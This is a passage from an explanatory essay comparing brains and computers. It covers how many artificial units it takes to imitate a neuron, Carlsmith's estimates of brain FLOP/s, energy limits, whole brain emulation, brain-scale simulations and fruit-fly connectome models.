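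The detailed cell was much harder to match. A good match took seven layers of 128 units, or 896 artificial neurons for one biological neuron. Each layer is a row of units that takes its inputs from the row before. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, gives a range of 600 to 900 units. St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron*, summarised the final version as five to eight layers and about 1,000 units.

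Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, one type of the proteins that respond to the chemical a synapse releases. NMDA receptors pass much more current if the voltage around them is already raised, so the effect of one synapse depends on recent activity at neighbouring synapses. They also act for tens of milliseconds, so inputs that arrive at different times can interact. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulated cell, a network with one layer of 128 units matched it as well as the seven-layer network had matched the full cell.

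How many layers it takes to match the full cell depends on how accurate the match must be. The main measure was the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike a higher chance of containing one than a randomly chosen millisecond without. Guessing would score 0.5. The seven-layer network scored 0.991 on the full cell, and a single layer of 128 units scored 0.977. The cell fired about once a second, so for each spike, the larger network wrongly ranked an average of about 9 of the 999 silent milliseconds above it, and the smaller one about 23. If those extra errors are acceptable, a seventh of the units is enough.

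*Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that the seven-layer network has 9.2 million parameters and that performance had almost stopped improving by four layers. Using each parameter once per millisecond takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, over ten thousand times the computation a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron needs. Even so, the network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the multi-compartment model it imitated.

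Beniaguev and colleagues called their result an upper bound, because a smaller network might exist that their training had failed to find. They released their data so that others could look for one. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler and colleagues matched the spikes of a detailed layer 5 cell with a few thousand parameters instead of millions. Their model is a single unit with internal memories that fade at different speeds and a small network that updates them from the latest inputs. If it uses each parameter once per millisecond, it needs around 10^7 FLOP/s, roughly a thousandth of what the seven-layer network needs. Much of the original network's size therefore came from using components poorly suited to tracking time.

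The cell in the experiment came from a rat, and other work suggests that a human neuron would take more units to match. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, report that networks of every depth tested imitated a human neuron from the cortex's upper layers less accurately than they imitated the equivalent rat neuron. Simulations suggest one reason is that the human cell's dendrites can produce about 25 separate NMDA-driven spikes at once, compared with 14 in the rat's.

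In 2026 the same group published a measure of complexity based on this approach. *FCI neuron TCNs*, by Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, describes how they trained a three-layer network to imitate each of 24 simulated neurons and converted its score into an index. The index is 0 if the network scores 0.999 and 1 if it scores only 0.9, so neurons that are harder to imitate get higher values. *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* attributes the higher values of human neurons mainly to the area and branching of their dendrites and to the density and behaviour of their NMDA receptors. The index ranks neurons by how hard they are to imitate but does not give the number of artificial units needed to match each one.

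### Exclusive-or in a single dendrite

Some researchers have looked for calculations that a real neuron can do and an artificial one cannot. The standard example is exclusive-or, which gives an output when exactly one of two inputs is on. An artificial neuron that fires when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold t can't do this. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so t must be above zero. To fire for either input alone, both weights must be at least t. Their sum is then at least 2t, so the neuron also fires when both inputs are on.

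In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported a property of human cortical neurons that gets around this limit. *Are Human Dendrites Different?* (Fişek and Häusser, 2020) describes their study as one of the first two to record from the dendrites of these neurons. Some dendrites produced calcium-driven spikes that were largest when the stimulus just reached the threshold and shrank as it grew stronger. Either of two inputs could therefore trigger a large spike alone, but both together would not.

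Gidon's team recorded the unusual response in human dendrites but demonstrated exclusive-or only in a computer model based on those recordings, though people often summarise the work as a human dendrite computing exclusive-or. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, tested the idea in models of three human neurons. The expected pattern appeared in at least 18 of every 20 runs when the inputs arrived at scattered times, but not at all when every synapse in a pathway acted at the same instant. Li and colleagues say the full effect still needs to be confirmed in living neurons.

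Even if the exclusive-or result holds up, it implies that only a few artificial neurons are needed to match one biological neuron. Three ordinary artificial neurons can compute exclusive-or. The first adds the two inputs. The second also adds them, then subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. The third subtracts twice the second neuron's output from the first's. With one input on, this gives 1 − 0 = 1, and with both on, 2 − 2 = 0. A single artificial neuron could also compute exclusive-or if its output rose and then fell as its input grew.

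### Copying a cell and doing its job

The thousand-to-one rate measures how hard a neuron is to imitate, which may be very different from how much useful work it does. Carlsmith compares a neuron with a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but cannot do everything a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing this more directly by training a single neuron on a task suited to a seven-layer network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that a cortical neuron could do it.

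Matching a neuron takes far fewer artificial units if the standard of accuracy is looser. *Dendrites and Efficiency* points out that earlier studies tried to reproduce a neuron's average firing rate instead of each spike. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues found that a two-layer network explained 94 per cent of the variation in a detailed neuron model's response, while a single layer explained 82 per cent. In 2018 Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues tested another simulated cell with lifelike inputs. They predicted its voltage with over 90 per cent accuracy by adding up the inputs and applying one nonlinear function to the total, which is nearly what a single artificial neuron does.

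The shape of dendrites may also limit how much computation they add. Dario Amodei, another of Carlsmith's advisers, argued that dendrites mostly apply nonlinear rules to sums of nearby inputs. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, if each addition takes 1 FLOP and each nonlinear rule takes 10, an update without dendrites takes 1,010 FLOP. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own rule, raises this to 1,120. The tree can't have more such branches than inputs, and even a separate rule for every input would raise the total only to about 12,000. The argument is weaker if spikes travelling back through the dendrites let distant branches affect one another, and it assumes that each rule takes few FLOP to compute.

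In the few cases where researchers know what a neuron does, its computation can be far simpler than the biological processes that carry it out. The dendrites and cell body of a locust neuron that helps the animal jump away from approaching objects appear to perform logarithms, addition and multiplication through elaborate electrical processes. A computer could do the same arithmetic in a few steps. Groups of neurons that drive rhythmic movements in a crab's stomach can produce almost the same rhythm with very different synapse strengths and channel properties, so a replacement wouldn't need to copy one exact set. Much of the chemistry inside a synapse may serve only to keep its strength steady, and computer memory can hold a value steady without simulating that chemistry.

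However, nobody knows what most neurons in the cortex are for, so nobody can check whether a simplified version leaves out something important. Eve Marder, who studies the crab circuit, told Carlsmith that some of its apparently redundant mechanisms help it change smoothly between modes of operation, and that most models fail to reproduce these smooth transitions. A better test than imitating a neuron is to build networks from more complex units and see whether those networks need fewer units. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses a network of Spieler's units in which researchers can vary the complexity of each neuron without changing its connections.

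For now, a safe upper estimate has to allow for the possibility that imitating each neuron takes a lot of computation. A lower estimate can't assume even one artificial neuron per biological neuron, because engineers might replace a whole circuit with a short calculation.

### Speed and memory

A processor is fast enough to simulate many neurons and connections in turn, so a computer doesn't need a separate physical part for each one. Suppose a connection acts once a second and each action takes one operation. A processor that does 10^9 operations per second can then simulate 10^9 connections, which requires a gigabyte of memory if the strength of each connection takes one byte. If each action takes 100 operations, the same processor can simulate only 10^7 connections. If the program has to check every connection every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, and each check takes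 one operation, the processor can simulate 10^6.

A simulation with too few processors runs slowly, but one with too little memory may not run at all. If each synaptic action takes one operation, a single such processor would need 150,000 seconds, or about 42 hours, to simulate one second of activity in the human cortex's 1.5 × 10^14 synapses. With 150,000 processors, the simulation could run in real time. Storing the synapses' strengths would take 150 terabytes in both cases. The number of connections therefore determines how much memory a machine needs, while the number of processors also depends on how fast each one is and how long the user is willing to wait.

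Programmers can sometimes save memory by doing more computation. Izhikevich ran a brain simulation whose synapse strengths would have taken 10,000 terabytes, more than the available memory, so the program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every step. A program can regenerate connections that follow a fixed recipe, but not strengths that store what a brain has learned.

Memory also has to be fast, because the processor in the example above must fetch a billion strengths every second. Processors often spend more time waiting for data than calculating. The brain largely avoids this problem because each synapse stores its own strength where it is used.

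### Why a parameter is not a synapse

Because connections determine memory, people often compare a network's parameters with a brain's synapses rather than neurons with neurons. But one parameter can correspond to many synapses, because a computer can use it in many places. An image-recognition network may apply the same nine weights at a million positions in a picture, so nine parameters define nine million connections. A brain has no known way to copy a strength from one synapse to a million others, so each part of the visual field needs its own synapses, which have to develop separately.

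Reusing layers would also reduce the memory needed for the seven-layer imitation. Beniaguev and colleagues note that a real neuron learns by changing its synapses, whereas the deeper layers of their network describe how the cell works and stay fixed. If cells of one type are similar enough, a computer could store those layers once for all of them, along with each cell's own synapse strengths. It would still have to run the layers separately for every cell, so reuse wouldn't reduce computation.

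Parameters are also more precise than synapses. Computers usually store each parameter in 16 or 32 bits during training, while measurements suggest that a synapse's strength has 2 to 5 bits of precision. But engineers often round a trained network's parameters to 8 or even 4 bits with little loss in performance. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough to represent a synapse's strength.

In other ways a synapse does more than a parameter. Its strength can change within a fraction of a second and then recover, or stay changed for years, so describing it may take several numbers. Synapses also appear and disappear throughout life, which changes the wiring. In most artificial networks, the parameters stay fixed once training ends, and the network holds recent information in the temporary outputs of its units. So a brain that stores a recent event by briefly strengthening some synapses may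 be using them for something an artificial network does without changing its parameters.

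## How many operations per second would match the human brain

A computer's speed is measured in operations per second, so comparing it with a brain means estimating how much calculation the brain's neurons and synapses do each second. Published estimates range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second. Much of this spread arises because some estimates are for a machine that can do what a person can do, while others are for a copy of a brain that is accurate down to its molecules.

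### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec's best-known estimate starts from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand the retina unusually well, and robot vision programs had to do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned that about a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and that each one signals an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image. The retina seems to process about ten such images a second, and robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection:

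1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He took the brain's volume to be about 100,000 times the retina's, which gave 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. An instruction is not quite a FLOP, but the difference is small on this scale. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, converted Moravec's figure to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

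Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special-purpose chips worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that fraction, and a three-hundredth might have sounded just as plausible.

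Moravec's estimate had grown over the years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls starting in the 1970s with 10^12, which he got by comparing switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits. In the mid-1980s he worked out the figure of 10^9 for the retina and scaled it up by number of neurons to get 10^13. In the 1990s he kept the retina figure but scaled it up by volume instead of by number of neurons, which raised the estimate tenfold to 10^14.

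Scaling up from the retina by neuron count gives a different estimate than scaling by volume because retinal neurons are small and tightly packed, so the retina has a larger share of the brain's neurons than of its volume. Moravec defended using volume, arguing that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one with the same energy and material. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has studied how to simulate whole brains, replied that retinal and brain tissue differ too much in structure, and preferred to count neurons.

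Neither choice gives a firm number. The 1998 paper puts 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, and that ratio of 1,000 would give only 10^12. Getting 10^13 requires leaving out the light-sensitive cells, which make up most of the retina's neurons. For volume, Moravec's ratio assumes a retina of about 0.02 grams, but another published figure is 0.4 grams, which would cut the estimate for the brain to about 4 × 10^12. After also trying synapses and energy use, Carlsmith found that Moravec's retina figure could lead to anything from 10^12 to 10^15.

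The retina also does more than Moravec allowed for. It adjusts to changes in brightness, anticipates where a moving object will be, and responds when an expected flash fails to appear. More recent models built to reproduce the retina's output need much more computation. In 2017 Eleanor Batty and colleagues trained a network to predict the spikes of primate retinal cells. Carlsmith estimates that it uses about 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, compared with Moravec's 1,000 instructions. A 2019 network for salamander cells uses about 10^7. Scaling these up to a whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

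These networks may be bigger than the job requires. The salamander figure assumes that 2,500 cells share one network, which would need about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to process a 50-by-50-pixel black-and-white image. A network that sorts much larger colour photographs into a thousand categories, ten times a second, needs only half as much computation.

### From image recognition to the whole brain

Moravec's calculation is an example of what Carlsmith calls the functional method, which scales up from a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do. Carlsmith also applied it to the visual cortex, using the photograph-sorting network. That network needs 10^10 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith's middle estimate multiplies this by a hundred, to 10^12, to match how reliably a person sees. If sorting images takes 1 per cent of the visual cortex's capacity, and the visual cortex has 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's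 neurons, the task uses 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain. Dividing 10^12 by that share gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

Carlsmith admits that the hundredfold allowance and the 1 per cent are nearly made up, and other choices gave him results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 operations per second. The share may not even be a meaningful quantity, and Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. Neurons in a mouse's visual cortex also respond to the mouse's own movements, so no separate piece of the cortex only sorts images.

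### Adding up signals at synapses

Carlsmith has more confidence in the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's cells well enough to reproduce what a person can do. The main cost comes from spikes arriving at synapses. The calculation multiplies the number of synapses by the number of spikes each receives per second and the FLOP needed to model each arrival:

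- Low: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s
- High: 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

Spike rates are low because spikes use a lot of energy. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that if neurons in the cortex averaged just 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He estimated that their actual average was 0.16 spikes per second.

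Beyond the synapses, computation is also needed to determine when each neuron fires. The simpler neuron models need between 100 and a million FLOP/s each, so 10^11 neurons would again need between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Learning may not add much. A rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on either side of it takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update, and Carlsmith estimates that gradient descent roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. Glial cells, which support neurons, may also process some information. They are about as numerous as neurons, but each uses only around 3 per cent as much energy, so Carlsmith doubts that they do most of the computing.

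The result depends heavily on the assumption that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. If a simulation had to update every synapse each millisecond, even 1 FLOP per update would require 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s in total.

Beniaguev and colleagues trained a seven-layer network to imitate one cortical neuron, and its computing needs imply a much higher figure. At 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per cell, 10^11 neurons would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. But most of the brain's neurons are small cerebellar cells, which should be far easier to imitate. Counting only the cortex's 16 billion neurons gives about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Using the smaller model that Spieler and colleagues published in 2023 lowers this to around 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range.

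Newer synapse measurements also lower the top of the range to 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, because the high calculation then uses 4 × 10^14 synapses instead of 10^15. But the 2025 finding that human cortical neurons are harder to imitate than rat ones suggests that models based on rat neurons underestimate the computation needed to match a human brain.

### The energy limit

We can use physics to limit the estimate without knowing how neurons work. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total disorder to fall, so the surroundings must absorb heat and become more disordered to compensate.

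Erasing one bit releases at least k × T × ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

To turn this into FLOP/s, suppose a computer adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps only the 8-bit answer. It starts with 16 bits and ends with 8, so it erases at least 8. With the brain's energy supply, it could do at most about 10^21 such operations per second. Today's digital circuits also erase many bits during the calculation, around 500 for an 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the maximum to about 10^19 operations per second.

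However, Landauer's principle limits only erasure, and computing doesn't always require it. A machine that kept one of the two original numbers along with their sum could recover the other, so it would have erased nothing. In theory, any computation can be done this way. If the brain worked like that, it could do the equivalent of more than 10^21 FLOP/s without breaking any physical law.

Most of the physicists and computer scientists Carlsmith asked thought this very unlikely, because such computing needs components that waste almost no energy, and neurons waste a great deal. A single spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times Landauer's minimum energy for one bit. Paul Christiano was confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP, the chemical that powers cells, to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 of these molecules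 per second, which would put the limit at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. This argument is more convincing than Landauer's principle alone, but it relies on a judgement about biology as well as on physics.

### Comparing communication

Carlsmith's fourth method, which he explored only briefly, compares how quickly brains and computers move information. A well-designed computer balances communication with computation, so if evolution produced a similar balance in the brain, the brain's communication speed might indicate its computing power.

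Christiano estimated that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. The V100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017, moves about 10^12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to other chips. It performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. Since the chip communicates faster at both distances, this comparison suggests that the brain does no more than 10^14 FLOP/s.

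Comparing memory instead gives a very different answer. Storing the strengths of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses at one byte each would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together would perform at least 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts counted each spike at a synapse as one step through a network. It found that supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP for each such step, which implies 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. This method is reliable only if brains and computers make similar trade-offs, and their very different balance of memory and speed is evidence that they don't.

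After weighing all four methods, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 per cent. Both judgements are consistent with less than 10^15 being enough.

### What it would take to copy a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom reached far higher numbers in their 2008 study of whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain in software closely enough that the copy behaves like the original. They estimated the speed needed to run such a copy at different levels of detail:

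| What the emulation keeps track of | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 |
| Voltages and currents inside each neuron | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of chemicals in cells | 10^25 |
| States of groups of proteins | 10^27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to be somewhere between individual spikes and chemical concentrations. Carlsmith warns that the attendees were hardly a random sample. He also thinks the table's figure for individual spikes is inconsistent with the method used for its other figures, because updating 10^15 synapses 1,000 times a second, at 10 FLOP per update, should take 10^19 FLOP per second.

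These numbers don't contradict Carlsmith's, because copying a brain can take far more computation than matching its abilities, just as simulating a neuron can take more than performing its function. The cost of hardware depends heavily on the level of detail. Grace calculated that, at 2015 prices, enough hardware for Moravec's estimate would cost about 3 dollars an hour, while enough for a simulation that tracks chemical concentrations would cost about a trillion dollars an hour.

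### Is the biology too poorly known?

Some of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted doubt that anyone knows enough to make such estimates. Eric Jonas thought that computation in dendrites alone could conceivably raise the number of operations needed by one to five orders of magnitude. Erik De Schutter argued that evolution works by adding complexity, so there is little reason to expect the brain's underlying design to be simple. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating a roundworm, said that people should plan for the worst case given this much uncertainty.

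An experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording supports the doubters. In 2017 they applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s. They could observe and alter every part of it, which no one can do with a brain, and engineers already knew how it worked. The methods found patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information. Their failure on a chip with a few thousand transistors is a reason to be cautious about their results on the brain.

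But not understanding a system can also make an estimate too high. Carlsmith imagines someone who applies the mechanistic method to a V100 chip without knowing what it is. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. At 1 FLOP per transistor per tick, the estimate would be 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what the chip can do. Most of the transistors do small parts of a larger operation, and the same may be true of synapses.

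Much therefore depends on where the burden of proof lies. Some experts start with a simple model that has had some success and ask for evidence that it omits something important, while others start with all the known biology and ask for evidence that each simplification is safe. Carlsmith leans towards the first group, but acknowledges that the people who agreed to talk to him may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates.

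### The case for much less

Several features of the brain suggest that a computer could do the same work with far fewer operations. Neurons are noisy, so the brain may use many of them to represent one quantity and average out their errors. A digital computer is reliable enough to store the quantity once. One study found that about ten variables could describe most of the activity in local networks of thousands of neurons. If that holds across the brain, modelling every neuron separately would take far more computation than necessary. Evolution was also limited to slow components that grow from a single cell, and it could only modify existing designs.

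In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, treats the brain's computation as a good upper bound on what AGI would need and argues for modest reductions to Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate. He discusses a more extreme claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, that human-level intelligence at human speed needs "ridiculously little" computing power. He also cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that was orders of magnitude higher than his own estimate.

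In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and that AI built on it would use computing power far more efficiently than today's systems do. He offers the human brain as proof that this is possible. The brain proves that human-level intelligence can run on 20 watts, but it doesn't show that the design is simple or that people will find it. Someone who thinks the brain does 10^20 FLOP/s of useful computation can accept the same proof without expecting human-level AI to run on little computing power.

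Christiano gave Carlsmith a reason to doubt the lowest estimates. People can do so many different things that the brain probably does at least some of them about as efficiently as possible while using most of its resources. If so, a machine that matched people at everything would need nearly as much computation as the brain uses, even if it could do most individual tasks with much less.

### One chip against one brain

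When Carlsmith published his report in 2020, a V100 cost around 10,000 dollars and performed about a tenth of his central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s. Nvidia's B200, which reached data centres around the start of 2025, performs about 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, the precision Carlsmith guessed would be adequate. This is several times his central figure, but about a twentieth of the top of his mechanistic range.

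The B200 falls much further short on memory. It holds a little under 200 gigabytes, while storing a separate strength for every synapse in the cortex would take 150 terabytes at one byte each. That would fill roughly 800 B200s, which together perform about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, well above Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

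## Brain-sized simulations and trained networks smaller than the brain

Several teams have run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain, but none of the simulations could reason or speak. This is evidence about whether having as many parts as a brain is enough for human-level intelligence. A trained network with about a two-hundredth as many parameters as the human cortex has synapses has outscored the best human contestant in a university mathematics competition, which is evidence about whether that many parts are required.

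### Simulations on the scale of the human brain

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Slower than real time by | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 10^15 | 4.3 million times | cat visual cortex, scaled up |
| IBM's Compass, 2012 | 530 billion | 1.4 × 10^14 | 1,542 times | macaque map and modelling |
| Digital Brain, 2022 | 86 billion | 4.8 × 10^13 | 65 to 119 times | one researcher's brain scans |
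| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | almost 10 million | 2.6 × 10^10 | 32 times | databases of mouse cells and connections |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 10^14 | not reported | brain scans |

Eugene Izhikevich needed 50 days on 27 ordinary processors to simulate one second of activity in a brain-sized model. According to a text from his institute, which Acamedia reproduces, the model's anatomy was based on the visual cortex of cats, and its synapses could not learn. The model produced alpha and gamma rhythms, waves of activity that also occur in living brains. A blogger who quoted Izhikevich's announcement of the run, in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, was more interested in how many neurons and connections the smallest and simplest brain that shows intelligence would have.

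IBM's run had six times as many neurons as a human brain, but they were very simple. In *10^14* (2012), Wong, Preissl and colleagues used the run to test the design of a brain-inspired chip called TrueNorth. Each core of the chip has 256 neurons and 256 input lines, and the synapse total counts all 65,536 places in each core where a line crosses a neuron. Each neuron had at most 256 inputs, compared with about 9,500 for a neuron in the human cortex. Popular Science's *Simulated Brain Ramps Up To Include 100 Trillion Synapses* (2012) reports that the cores formed 77 regions, with long-distance links based on a map of the macaque brain and local links based on modelling. The run took about 13 minutes to simulate half a second of activity, and it measured only how well the program used additional processors. Wong and colleagues said they had not built a realistic simulation of the human brain.

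The Digital Brain came closer to imitating a particular person. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, started from brain scans of one team member. The scans measured how much grey matter each small block of the brain contained and gave estimates of how strongly fibres linked the blocks, though they could not show single connections. From these data, the researchers set the number of neurons in each block and the chance that neurons in two blocks connect. They then adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the model's simulated blood-flow signals matched those from the scanner. At rest, the two sets of signals had a correlation of 0.93, which is less impressive given that the researchers had tuned the model to match them.

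In a second test, one of the researchers looked at 30 pictures in the scanner and rated how pleasant each one felt. The team made the model's main visual area follow the recorded activity, let the signals spread through the rest of the simulated brain, and predicted the ratings from the result. The predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.575, so they accounted for about a third of the variation. But the model received activity from a living brain that had already processed the pictures, so it never processed one itself. The full number of neurons may not have mattered, because Lu and colleagues fitted the model using only 200 million neurons and found that larger versions gave very similar signals.

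In September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (*CerebroSim*) used LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, to simulate twice as many synapses. They also drew the connections at random, using statistics from brain scans, and kept them fixed. The output they show is the firing of 5,638 neurons in two conditions, one meant to resemble a healthy brain and the other epilepsy. Like Izhikevich, they can save memory by regenerating synapses whenever a neuron fires.

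CerebroSim ran at 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range for matching the brain but only about 1 per cent of the processors' theoretical maximum. Most of their capacity went unused while they waited for spikes and synapse data. This fits the view in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) that memory and the links between processors now limit simulations of mammal brains more than raw speed does.

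Other recent projects simulate fewer neurons in more detail. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) and the Allen Institute simulated a mouse cortex, dividing each neuron into many interacting compartments. Each second of simulated activity took 32 seconds to compute (*Simulation of How Brain Works*, 2025). The wiring came from the Allen Institute's databases of mouse cells and connections, according to GeekWire. The Allen Institute hopes to use the simulation to study how seizures spread and how brain waves affect attention, but nobody has connected it to a body or taught it anything.

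In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) estimated that a network with 20 billion neurons, as many as the human cortex, would fit on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. The largest network they ran, on a different machine, had about 230 million neurons. Futurism's *Computer Brain* wrongly describes the team as having already demonstrated the cortex-sized network on JUPITER, though such a run may follow. Markus Diesmann, who leads the project, expects large networks to do things that small ones can't.

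Computers made from brain-inspired chips still have far fewer neurons and synapses than the human brain. Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University announced in August 2025, combines 960 such chips and has over 2 billion artificial neurons and 100 billion synapses. Its makers demonstrated it by running a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the abilities it showed came from the model's training.

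These runs can't show that a brain's worth of neurons is not enough. If someone observed a person's brain for half a second, while the person had no question to answer and no way to reply, they would see no sign of intelligence either. The claim that a brain's worth of neurons is enough also assumes that the neurons are suitably arranged, and the people who built these models had no way of knowing what the right arrangement was. Random connections between blocks of tissue are very unlikely to be suitable.

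Copying the right arrangement from a real brain would be slow and expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping one neuron and its connections has fallen from $16,500 for the first roundworm map to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammal neurons are harder to trace. A map would also leave out much of what determines how each neuron behaves. The University of Warwick reports that a review of attempts to copy living brains found measurement to be a bigger obstacle than computing power.

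### Small networks with a fly's wiring

Researchers have mapped the connections of an adult fruit fly's brain, which makes it possible to test real wiring in a simulation. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) turned one map into a network of 127,400 integrate-and-fire neurons. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection, and the likely chemical transmitter determined whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. The researchers had to choose only one number, the effect of a single synapse, which was the same throughout the network.

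When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, that neuron fired in only 1 run out of 100. The shuffled networks had as many neurons and connections as the original, so the difference came entirely from how the connection strengths were arranged.

Shiu and colleagues also tested the model against living flies. They activated 106 types of neuron one at a time in the model, then used light to activate the same types in real flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its feeding tube, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did, so it was right about 101 of the 106.

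Newer maps include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can connect the network to a simulated body. In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues did this with 172,433 neurons and no training (*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*). Their simulated flies walked around obstacles and reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources, compared with 18 per cent when the wiring was shuffled.

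The network contributed less to the fly's navigation than these numbers suggest. A rule the researchers wrote by hand compares the smell on the left and right and calculates the turn. The network supplies a single number that determines whether the fly turns towards the smell or away from it, and how sharply. In one arena with three sources, flies with shuffled wiring reached an average of 0.1 sources. When the researchers replaced the network's number with a constant, the same flies reached 2.55.

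Minnick and colleagues also got the flies to avoid a smell by weakening certain synapses whenever the smell came with a simulated punishment signal. At first, the punishment signal alone had almost the same effect, so the flies hadn't learned to associate it with the smell. They learned the association only after the researchers cut one class of connection to 15 per cent of its original strength.

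A month later, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt this experiment in *The cyborg fly* and also found that the navigation came from the hand-written rule. His own tests used wiring maps from one female and one male fly. In both, the wiring extended the feeding tube towards sugar and made a leg resist being pushed. The male's wiring also triggered a take-off signal when an object loomed. But neither network could hold the body up, coordinate six legs or fly stably without an added controller.

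Training can fill such gaps. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the fly's wiring as the architecture of a whole-body controller. But Minnick and colleagues point to another experiment in which a trained decoder made a fly's body walk using a worm's wiring, so good walking after training is weak evidence that the wiring was right.

A network with a fly's wiring can therefore reproduce some of the fly's reflexes, though not most of its behaviour. CerebroSim has about 500,000 times as many neurons, yet Feng and colleagues report no behaviour as recognisable as reaching for sugar. This is a reason for people trying to build intelligence to put more effort into finding the right wiring than into adding neurons.

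### Parameters against synapses

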